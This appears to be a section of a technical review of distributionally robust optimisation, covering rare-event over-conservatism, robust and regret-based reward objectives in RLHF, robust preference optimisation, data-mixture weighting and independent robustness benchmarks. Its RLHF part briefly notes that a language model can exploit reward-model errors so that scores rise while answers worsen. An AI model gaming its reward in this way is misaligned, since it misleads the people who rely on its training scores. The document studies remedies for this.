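A Wasserstein ball can also exaggerate the probability of a rare event that is present in the data. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with power-supply planning. Demand is 1, 1.5 or 2 units in 99% of cases and 4 units in 1%. Moving probability from 2 to 4 covers a distance of 2, so a radius of 0.15 lets the adversary move 7.5 percentage points. The probability of the extreme event rises from 1% to 8.5%, and the planner adds 1.5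 units of capacity instead of 0.5.

Their remedy measures distance by a mixture of the two standard measures:

$$(1-a)\,W_1(Q,\hat P)+a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\hat P).$$

The KL term heavily penalizes large relative changes in probability. With $a=0.97$, the probability of the extreme event rises only to 4.8% in the example. But the mixture helps only if the radius suits the new distance. The reported distribution lies at a combined distance of about 0.04, and a combined radius of 0.15 would let the probability rise to about 10%, more than with the Wasserstein distance alone.

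In their main tests, Shen and colleagues therefore resampled the data to set both radii at the same 95% confidence level. They planned wind, solar and storage capacity for a small power network, using ten years of records split into training and test periods.

| Measure | Wasserstein DRO | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case probability of the extreme event (2.2% in the data) | 15.0% | 7.5% |
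| Storage capacity | 55.5 MWh | 27.7 MWh |
| Daily cost under normal test conditions | 159,800 yuan | 146,200 yuan |
| Energy shortfall per day in extreme test conditions | 166.4 MWh | 165.2 MWh |

Costs in normal conditions fell by 8.5% compared with Wasserstein DRO, and the shortfall in extreme conditions did not increase. In this case, removing unrealistic distributions improved average performance without weakening the protection. The plan may still cost more in normal conditions than one made without robustness. The method is also slower. On a network with 118 connection points, the solution time rose from about 22 minutes to an hour.

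The method needs no additional data, but it relies on the recorded frequency of rare events being roughly right. Ten years of weather data may contain too few extreme events to show how often they occur, and climate change may make them more common. The KL term also confines the adversary to scenarios already in the data, so the combined set can't include new ones as a Wasserstein ball can.

The same limit could harm rare groups in classification. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, and group DRO can multiply their weight by up to 86. A strong KL term would prevent most of that increase, even though the images don't show whether such birds will stay rare.

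## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained against uncertain rewards?

Worst-case training can be too conservative about uncertain rewards, just as it can about data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learned from people's preferences scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model can exploit errors in the reward model, so scores may keep rising while the answers get worse. Lowering uncertain scores guards against this, but it can make good answers less likely. In a 2026 experiment, comparing regrets avoided most of that loss. Group DRO has raised language models' average quality in some tests and lowered it in others.

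### Deriving the robust reward

Suppose the reward model gives each answer a distribution $p$ of possible rewards instead of a single score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let an adversary replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$, but charge it $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence:

$$\tilde r=\inf_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

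The adversary's best choice is $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. The KL term then equals $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]-\beta\log Z$. The expected rewards cancel, which leaves

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If the reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this becomes

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

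At $\beta=1$, an answer with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1.0 scores 0.5, while one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2 scores 0.78. The robust learner therefore ranks the second answer higher, even though it is worse on average. It ranks the first answer higher only when $\beta$ exceeds 2.4.

If the means are right, this preference lowers average reward. The argument for the penalty is that training searches a huge number of answers for high scores, and the reward model will overrate many of those it finds. The penalty helps only if $\sigma$ is large for those answers. Hahami and colleagues also show that Bayesian averaging over the uncertainty, with no adversary, turns the penalty into a bonus. The two answers would then score 1.5 and 0.82.

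RLHF usually already has a KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to its starting point. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for both penalties for simplicity, but each penalty could have its own.

### When the penalty goes below the worst estimate

In practice, the distribution often comes from an ensemble of separately trained reward models. A very large $\beta$ gives the ensemble's average score, and a very small $\beta$ gives its lowest score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that using the lowest score can hurt performance because it is so conservative. Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score, as in the formula for normally distributed rewards.

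The variance rule can score an answer lower than any model in the ensemble does. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a reward of 1 and the other two give it −1.

| $\beta$ | Exact robust reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the variance rule gives −2.96, although no model rates the answer below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this rule for small ensembles, because the distribution's shape is hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

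*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes how too much pessimism in training leads the learner to underestimate good policies (ways of answering) and exclude them.

### Regret in place of reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training should guard against high regret instead of low reward. As in Agarwal and Zhang's method, regret compares a policy with the best one under the same conditions, which here are the possible rewards.

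Take one prompt whose possible answers have estimated rewards $\hat r_i$, and let the policy give answer $i$ the probability $\pi_i$. The adversary may change the rewards by a total of $\delta$. To lower the expected reward as much as possible, it takes the whole amount from the most likely answer, so DRO maximises

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i.$$

The penalty ignores which answers the reward model ranks highest, and the policy can reduce it only by spreading its probability more evenly. To increase regret, the adversary instead raises the reward of an answer that the policy rarely gives. Raising answer $i$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta(1-\pi_i)$ to the regret of not always choosing that answer. The worst-case regret to minimise is therefore

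$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

An answer with a low estimated reward needs little probability, because even a large increase in its reward would not put it far ahead of the others. The table shows the best policies for three answers, A, B and C, with estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.

| Method | $\delta$ | Probability of A, B and C | Average estimated reward |
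|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 |
| DRO | 1 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.90 |
| Regret | 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.92 |
| DRO | 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.60 |
| Regret | 2 | 53%, 43%, 3% | 0.88 |

At $\delta=2$, the DRO policy chooses the worst answer a third of the time, while the policy that minimises regret chooses it only 3% of the time. But a very large $\delta$ also pushes the regret-minimising policy towards equal probabilities, so the size of the uncertainty set still matters.

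Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as DRO's at the same $\delta$. Under that assumption, however, ordinary training does best, because it always picks the top answer. The theorem supports regret over DRO, but does not show that either protects against a reward model that ranks a bad answer first.

### Turning regret into a training method

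The set of possible answers is far too large to list. Wang and colleagues therefore adapted group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt and score them with the reward model.
2. Set $\delta$ according to how far the language model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence.
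3. Add a bonus to each score, proportional to $\delta\,e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}$. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the bonus favours a few answers.
4. Compare the adjusted scores within the group and make the better answers more likely.

The bonus is largest for answers that score well but are still unlikely. It adds little computation because the model already calculates each answer's probability when generating it. The method replaces the exact maximum with a smooth version and rescales the probabilities within each sample, so the theorem does not guarantee its results.

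Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters. An imperfect reward model supplied the training scores, and a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The two reward models gave the higher score to the same answer in 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. The table gives the highest gold reward that each method reached, averaged over five runs, and the training score at that point, both as improvements over the starting model.

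| Method | Gold reward | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Regret, bonus for one answer only | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Regret, full method | 1.43 | 2.53 |

DRO improved reward 38% less than GRPO did, while the full regret method improved it 13% more. These rewards are averages over ordinary prompts, so minimising regret raised average quality here. This is possible because ordinary RLHF optimises an imperfect score even on familiar prompts. Robust methods have less room to improve a classifier's average accuracy, because ordinary classifiers already train on the distribution used to measure it.

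The full method's advantage over GRPO depends on more than the regret criterion, because the simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one answer, did worse than GRPO, although it still beat DRO by 0.38. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to tune the method's settings, so 1.43 may be optimistic. When the training reward model agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, all the methods performed similarly, because there were few errors to exploit.

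### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies group DRO to this setting by minimising the highest loss among groups. Other methods use broader sets of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies DRO to both the reward model and the language model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows the prompts, answers and preferences all to shift.

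Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that such broad sets let the adversary emphasise prompts and answers that are very unlikely. In their method, the adversary can change only the preferences. If a share $q$ of annotators prefers an answer, the adversary can move that share by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, where $\rho$ is the radius. At $\rho=0.1$, a 90% preference falls to about 80%, and any preference weaker than about 65% is treated as a tie. If each pair has only one yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

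They fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small language model, and used a reward model to compare its answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. To add noise, they reversed each preference with a fixed probability.

| Method | Win rate, no noise | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Robust, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| Robust, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

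With accurate preferences, the small radius improved average quality and the large one reduced it. The large radius helped only when 60% of preferences were reversed. Most preferences are then wrong, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage. With no noise and GPT-4o-mini judging the answers instead, DPO narrowly beat the robust method at every radius.

In a second task, the models wrote reward functions for allocating calls in a maternal health programme. Without noise in the preferences, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and the robust method won 35.3%. With 30% of preferences reversed, DPO's win rate fell to 45.0% and the robust method's rose to 63.9%. Such a large improvement under noise is hard to explain, so these win rates may not be reliable.

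*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines group DRO with small changes to prompts and a limit $\rho$ on the share of preferences that the adversary may reverse. This limit has the same effect as the radius in the earlier one-feature classifier. The best model gives the preferred answer a probability of $1-\rho$, relative to the starting model, and learns no preference once $\rho$ reaches one half.

The methods were tested on preferences built from a dataset of emotional texts, clustered by similarity into six groups. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model ranked the preferred answer first. In the last two columns, the groups, prompts and preferences all shift.

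| Model and method | Average | Worst group | Average under shift | Worst group under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, group DRO | 84.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Wasserstein DPO | 84.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, combined method | 87.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 88.8 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, group DRO | 89.0 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.9 |
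| Llama-3.2-1B, Wasserstein DPO | 87.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 81.2 |

Without a shift, group DRO lowered Qwen's average accuracy by 2.0 points and did not raise its worst-group accuracy. On Llama, it raised both figures by less than a point. The combined method raised Qwen's worst-group accuracy by 7.3 points without lowering the average. Because the groups are clusters of similar texts, these results do not show how the methods would affect different groups of people.

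Jian and Yang also tested Llama-3.1-8B on six general benchmarks. Its mean score was 41.8 with DPO and, with the combined method, 42.4 at $\rho=0$, 43.0 at $\rho=0.005$ and 42.1 at $\rho=0.01$. The robust model therefore kept its general abilities, but such small differences are weak evidence about which radius is best.

### Choosing the mix of training text

The DoReMi method uses group DRO to decide how much pretraining text to take from each domain, such as books, code or Wikipedia. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), DoReMi minimises the excess loss over a reference model in the domain where that excess is largest. Excess loss resembles regret, but the comparison is with the reference model instead of the best model for each domain. The domain weights can swing widely during training because each step uses a noisy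 sample, so DoReMi averages them over the whole run.

*Chameleon* (2025) compares DoReMi with simple baselines and its own method, which gives more weight to domains that resemble the others. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The averages count every domain equally. The baseline weights SlimPajama's seven domains equally and uses hand-chosen weights for the Pile's 17 domains.

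| Data | Average: baseline | Average: DoReMi | Average: *Chameleon* | Worst domain: baseline | Worst domain: DoReMi | Worst domain: *Chameleon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama, 684 million parameters | 24.20 | 23.34 | 22.31 | 49.00 | 46.48 | 42.59 |
| SlimPajama, 1.2 billion parameters | 16.86 | 17.17 | 15.03 | 34.74 | 33.05 | 29.58 |
| The Pile | 23.05 | 21.45 | 19.94 | 47.59 | 38.36 | 34.90 |

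DoReMi improved perplexity on the worst domain in all three comparisons and average perplexity in two. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the average got slightly worse, mainly because perplexity on books rose from 28.25 to 32.66. *Chameleon*'s method has no worst-case objective, yet it did better than DoReMi on both measures every time. Worst-domain perplexity is an imperfect measure of DoReMi's goal, though, because DoReMi targets excess loss and some domains have high perplexity simply because their text is hard to predict.

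*GRAPE* (2025) chooses the mix for a set of target tasks instead. It gives more weight to tasks that are improving slowly, and then to the domains that help those tasks most.

### Reasoning problems

Average performance improved most consistently in reasoning training. The reweighting method in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, described earlier, raised average accuracy on all six benchmarks at all three model sizes. The paper also tests a version that leaves the weights unchanged and varies how many attempts the model makes at each problem. This version averages four attempts per problem but gives more to groups where extra attempts should make training less noisy. In the idealised case, a group whose training signal has four times the variance gets twice as many attempts.

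This version also improved all 18 results. For the largest model, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 62.0% to 67.8%.

The worst-group test on MATH problems mentioned earlier covered only reweighting. In that test, a more standard form of group DRO reached 37.7%, about two points below the paper's version. The standard form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups. The paper's version smooths each group's loss over time, which spread the weight over about 24 groups and made the weights less sensitive to noise.

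## Which remedies hold up in independent comparisons?

Most of the gains described so far come from tests that a method's inventors designed and ran. When other researchers give every method the same tuning budget, worst-case training has no consistent advantage on tabular data such as census records. On images and text, simple balancing raises worst-group accuracy about as much as group DRO, and retraining only the last layer raises it slightly more. How testers choose each method's settings often affects the results more than which method they use.

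### The first large benchmarks

In 2021 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training performed better on average than the leading methods for unfamiliar data. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* and were more optimistic. But the large gains they reported came from pretraining and from adding altered copies of the training examples, not from a worst-case objective. The best method also varied across datasets and shifts.

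WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts that Sagawa helped to assemble, appeared in the same year. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that the WILDS evaluation covered only four methods on five datasets. Their own benchmark has 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, online comments, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They tried 16 randomly drawn settings for each method on each dataset, then reran the best setting with three random seeds.

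### Balancing and last-layer retraining against DRO

In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, group labels are unavailable, even for validation. Methods that need groups use the classes instead, so group DRO minimises the highest class loss. Resampling draws every class equally often, and reweighting gives rare classes more weight. DFR and CRT both retrain the last layer, in different ways. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

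| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 60.2 | 48.2 | 62.9 | 50.2 | 57.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Group DRO, by class | 73.1 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 61.5 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
| Resampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 66.8 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
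| Reweighting | 71.9 | 69.6 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 73.7 | 63.6 |
| Last layer, DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 66.2 |
| Last layer, CRT | 76.3 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 74.6 | 66.1 |

The means depend heavily on CheXpert, where almost any form of balancing adds more than 30 points. Without that dataset, group DRO's lead over ordinary training shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.0, and DFR's from 6.3 to 3.8. CVaR then falls 3.0 points below ordinary training.

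DFR's result on Waterbirds may also overstate how well the method works. DFR usually refits the classifier on held-out data, and birds on unusual backgrounds are far more common in the held-out Waterbirds images than in the training images. Class balancing alone would not produce such a favourable mix.

To find out why last-layer retraining works, Yang and colleagues separately balanced the data for the feature-learning part of the network and for the final classifier. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with misleading features, such as Waterbirds, and by 11.9 points where one class was rare. When some attribute was rare but did not predict the label, balancing the classifier's data brought no gain, and balancing the feature-learning data added only 1.1 points. Neither kind of balancing helped when the test data contained attributes that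 never appeared in training.

Larger pretraining datasets raised worst-group accuracy consistently in the same benchmark, which fits Wiles and colleagues' finding and the earlier comparison of CLIP models.

The ranking in the table doesn't account for average accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rises together with "adjusted accuracy", but that measure weights every group equally, so it doesn't show how much robustness reduces accuracy on typical data. The reduction on CheXpert was probably large, as it was in the comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues.

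In the tuned tests of Sagawa and colleagues, balancing lowered average accuracy about as much as group DRO did, and the 2025 study of last-layer retraining found mostly modest changes. So the methods that need less computing time sometimes protect the worst group better, but they don't eliminate the loss in average accuracy.

Balancing also needs regularisation, as group DRO does. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) sampled rare CelebA groups more often during training. Under standard training, this hardly changed test accuracy on blond men, because the network already fitted its training examples. The oversampling worked as intended when they trained with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds noise to every training step. Adding noise without a formal privacy guarantee gave results competitive with the leading robust methods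 on five datasets.

### How the choice of settings decides the result

A training run produces many versions of a model, and someone has to choose one. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training without group labels. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with choosing the best version using the test data.

| Highest validation score on | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MetaShift | Mean of six datasets |
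|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| All classes, weighted equally | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| All examples | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Choosing a model by average accuracy can undo most of what a robust method gained, while choosing by worst-class accuracy loses little of that gain and needs only the ordinary class labels. This partly solves the model-selection problem that Zhai and colleagues had with DORO.

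The rule works when the neglected group makes up a large part of its class or when the model does badly on the whole class. Suppose a group forms 5% of a class and the model gets 40% of it right, along with 98% of the rest. Accuracy on the class is still 95.1%, so the score barely reflects the problem. Group labels are worth collecting in such a case. In Yang and colleagues' tests, using them in training also made group DRO do much better, but did not help ordinary training or Just Train Twice.

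The choice of rule can hide a trade-off. Suppose robust training saves three versions of a model:

| Version | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 91% | 88% |
| Middle | 94% | 75% |
| Late | 95% | 45% |

A tester who selects by average accuracy picks the late version and concludes that robust training changes neither average nor worst-group accuracy. One who selects by worst-group accuracy picks the early version and reports a large gain in that measure, with a four-point loss in average accuracy. Neither reports the middle version, which has most of the gain and loses only one point. Publishing both accuracies for all three versions would let readers choose for themselves.

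How testers select models can also exaggerate a trade-off. If they pick the ordinary model by average accuracy and the robust one by worst-group accuracy, part of the difference between the models comes from using different selection rules. Tan and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting their ordinary models, as well as their robust ones, for performance on every group.

Accuracy measured on a small group is noisy. With 100 validation examples and a true accuracy of 80%, a group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. If 16 settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy among them will be about 87% on average. A tester may therefore give up average accuracy for an apparent worst-group gain that is due to chance.

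Other measures can also get worse as worst-group accuracy improves. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. For example, if 500 of 10,000 patients are ill, a model that detects half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy patients has a precision of 72%. A second model that classifies 85% of each group correctly raises the lower group accuracy from 50% to 85%, but it wrongly flags 1,425 healthy patients. Its precision is therefore only 23%, and its average accuracy is 85%, compared with 96.6% for the first model.

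### When the relationship between inputs and answers changes

The benchmarks above mostly change how common each kind of example is. In tabular data, the right answer for the same inputs often changes as well. To study such changes, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called WhyShift from US census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They tested 22 methods, including CVaR, chi-squared DRO, the DORO versions of both, and group DRO. They tried 200 configurations of each method for each pair of training and test populations.

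Liu and Namkoong, who both worked on WhyShift, are not entirely neutral about DRO. Liu also led the work on Geometric Wasserstein DRO, which WhyShift did not include, and Namkoong helped develop several of the DRO methods it did include. Their largely unfavourable conclusion about DRO is more convincing because they had reason to favour it.

The next table covers the seven shifts they examined most closely. The second column shows the fall in accuracy of a tuned XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. The third shows how much of that fall comes from a changed relationship between inputs and answers. The rest comes from a different mix of inputs.

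| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Due to changed answers | DRO competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trip length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | yes |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | no |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | yes |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | no |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | no |
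| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | no |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | yes |

In the wider benchmark, changed answers also accounted for over half of the fall in accuracy in 87% of the pairs where it fell by more than eight points. Remedies that let only the inputs shift, such as the method of Duchi and colleagues, avoid many unrealistic distributions, but on census data they would also exclude the most common kind of harmful shift. Assuming that only the inputs shift is safer for photographs and text, where people usually decide the label by looking at the input.

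DRO was competitive in three of the seven cases, with no obvious link to the type of shift. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six. But the trees lost about as much accuracy between populations as other models did, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the trees fitted the original population better. Comparing trees with DRO also mixes the effect of the training method with that of the model type, because WhyShift ran DRO on neural networks. Methods for imbalanced data, which used XGBoost, did no better than XGBoost alone.

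The results also depended on how model settings were chosen. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, the team used Californian data to select models by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy or the smallest gap between groups. All three rules gave similar accuracy in Puerto Rico. Selecting models on a small labelled sample from Puerto Rico clearly improved DRO and the tree ensembles but did little for the balancing methods. Some DRO configurations did suit the new population, but the team could not identify them from Californian data. The same problem arises in choosing a radius.

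A missing feature explained most of the fall in accuracy in Puerto Rico. The errors were concentrated among educated people in professional jobs, and Liu and colleagues guessed that English proficiency affected income differently there. When they added it to the data, XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, while accuracy in California stayed at about 82%. As in the two-group example, adding a feature did not reduce average accuracy. The same feature did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota.

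Many popular fairness datasets are weak tests of this problem. On Adult and COMPAS, a model trained on the largest demographic group did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group. One model can then work well for both groups, so a robust method that loses little average accuracy on such data may still lose much more under harder shifts.

### Newer comparisons

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues updated WhyShift to cover eight datasets, 172 pairs of populations, 45 methods and about 90,000 configurations. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius. For tabular data, someone with limited time should therefore probably try a better base model before a more elaborate uncertainty set.

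Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, provide another 15 tabular tasks. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, object that such benchmarks, by design, contain some stable relationship for a model to learn. They used two cases where this was doubtful: predicting which customers of an American online shop would stop buying after a new kind of promotion, and predicting deaths in intensive care in a region whose hospitals supplied no training data.

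Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Group DRO, with time periods or regions as its groups, raised AUROC from 0.659 to 0.670 for customers and from 0.852 to 0.868 for patients. On the patient data, this was the smallest gain of the seven robust methods. Blending pairs of training examples, a simpler method, reached 0.881. Duan and colleagues' own DRO variant did best on both tasks, at 0.689 and 0.914, but that result is not independent.

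These scores cover only unfamiliar months and regions, so they do not measure how much average accuracy is lost by making a model robust. They also cannot show whether a model's probabilities are too pessimistic, because AUROC stays the same if all its predictions move closer to 50% but keep their order.

Comparisons should become easier to run with the Python library described in *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which includes 14 forms of DRO and 79 combinations of method and model. With 10,000 examples, its version of CVaR that allows shifts only in the inputs takes about 3 seconds, while an earlier implementation took more than two hours. The paper compares running times, not accuracy, and the release it describes lacks group DRO. Its authors include inventors of several of the methods, but others can use the shared code to test the methods on equal terms.

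### The remedies compared

The table combines these benchmarks with the results from earlier sections. Effects on average accuracy are relative to ordinary training unless otherwise noted.

| Remedy | Cause addressed | Information needed | Effect on average accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller radius, chosen on held-out data | Sets far larger than sampling error requires | Held-out data from the expected population | Little loss, sometimes a slight gain | Strong theory, but little protection against real shifts |
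| Dropping the highest losses | Wrong labels and outliers | Noise level, and group labels for tuning | From 3 points below to 10 above plain DRO | Moderate: mostly inventors' tests, and no clear advantage in WhyShift |
| Regret instead of loss | Groups that are harder for every model | Lowest reachable loss for each group | Better than DRO when noise differs between groups | Good theory, few experiments |
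| Strong penalties or early stopping | Networks that fit every training example | Group or class labels for tuning | Usually lower, because the weights begin to matter | Good for images and text |
| Blends and limits on average loss | Real conflict between groups | A decision about how much to give up | Controlled directly on the training data | Good theory, mostly small experiments |
| Group DRO | Sets that allow free reweighting | Group labels | Usually up to 4 points lower, at worst about 10 | Many independent tests, with mixed results |
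| Inferred groups and learned adversaries | Missing group labels | Often a small labelled validation set | Usually lower | Mostly inventors' tests; Just Train Twice barely beat ordinary training in the 12-dataset benchmark |
| Unlabelled data, neighbour graphs and generators | Unrealistic distributions | Suitable extra data, or assumptions about similarity | From clear gains to about 10 points lower | Weak: inventors' tests only |
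| Balancing classes or groups | Rare classes or groups | Class or group labels | About 2 points lower in tuned tests | Good: independent tests put it level with group DRO |
| Last-layer retraining | Classifiers that rely on misleading features | A small balanced dataset | Mostly modest changes | Good: highest mean in the 12-dataset benchmark |
| Better features or pretraining | Models that cannot serve all groups at once | New features or more varied data | Often no loss, sometimes a gain | Good, though a new feature must suit the target population |
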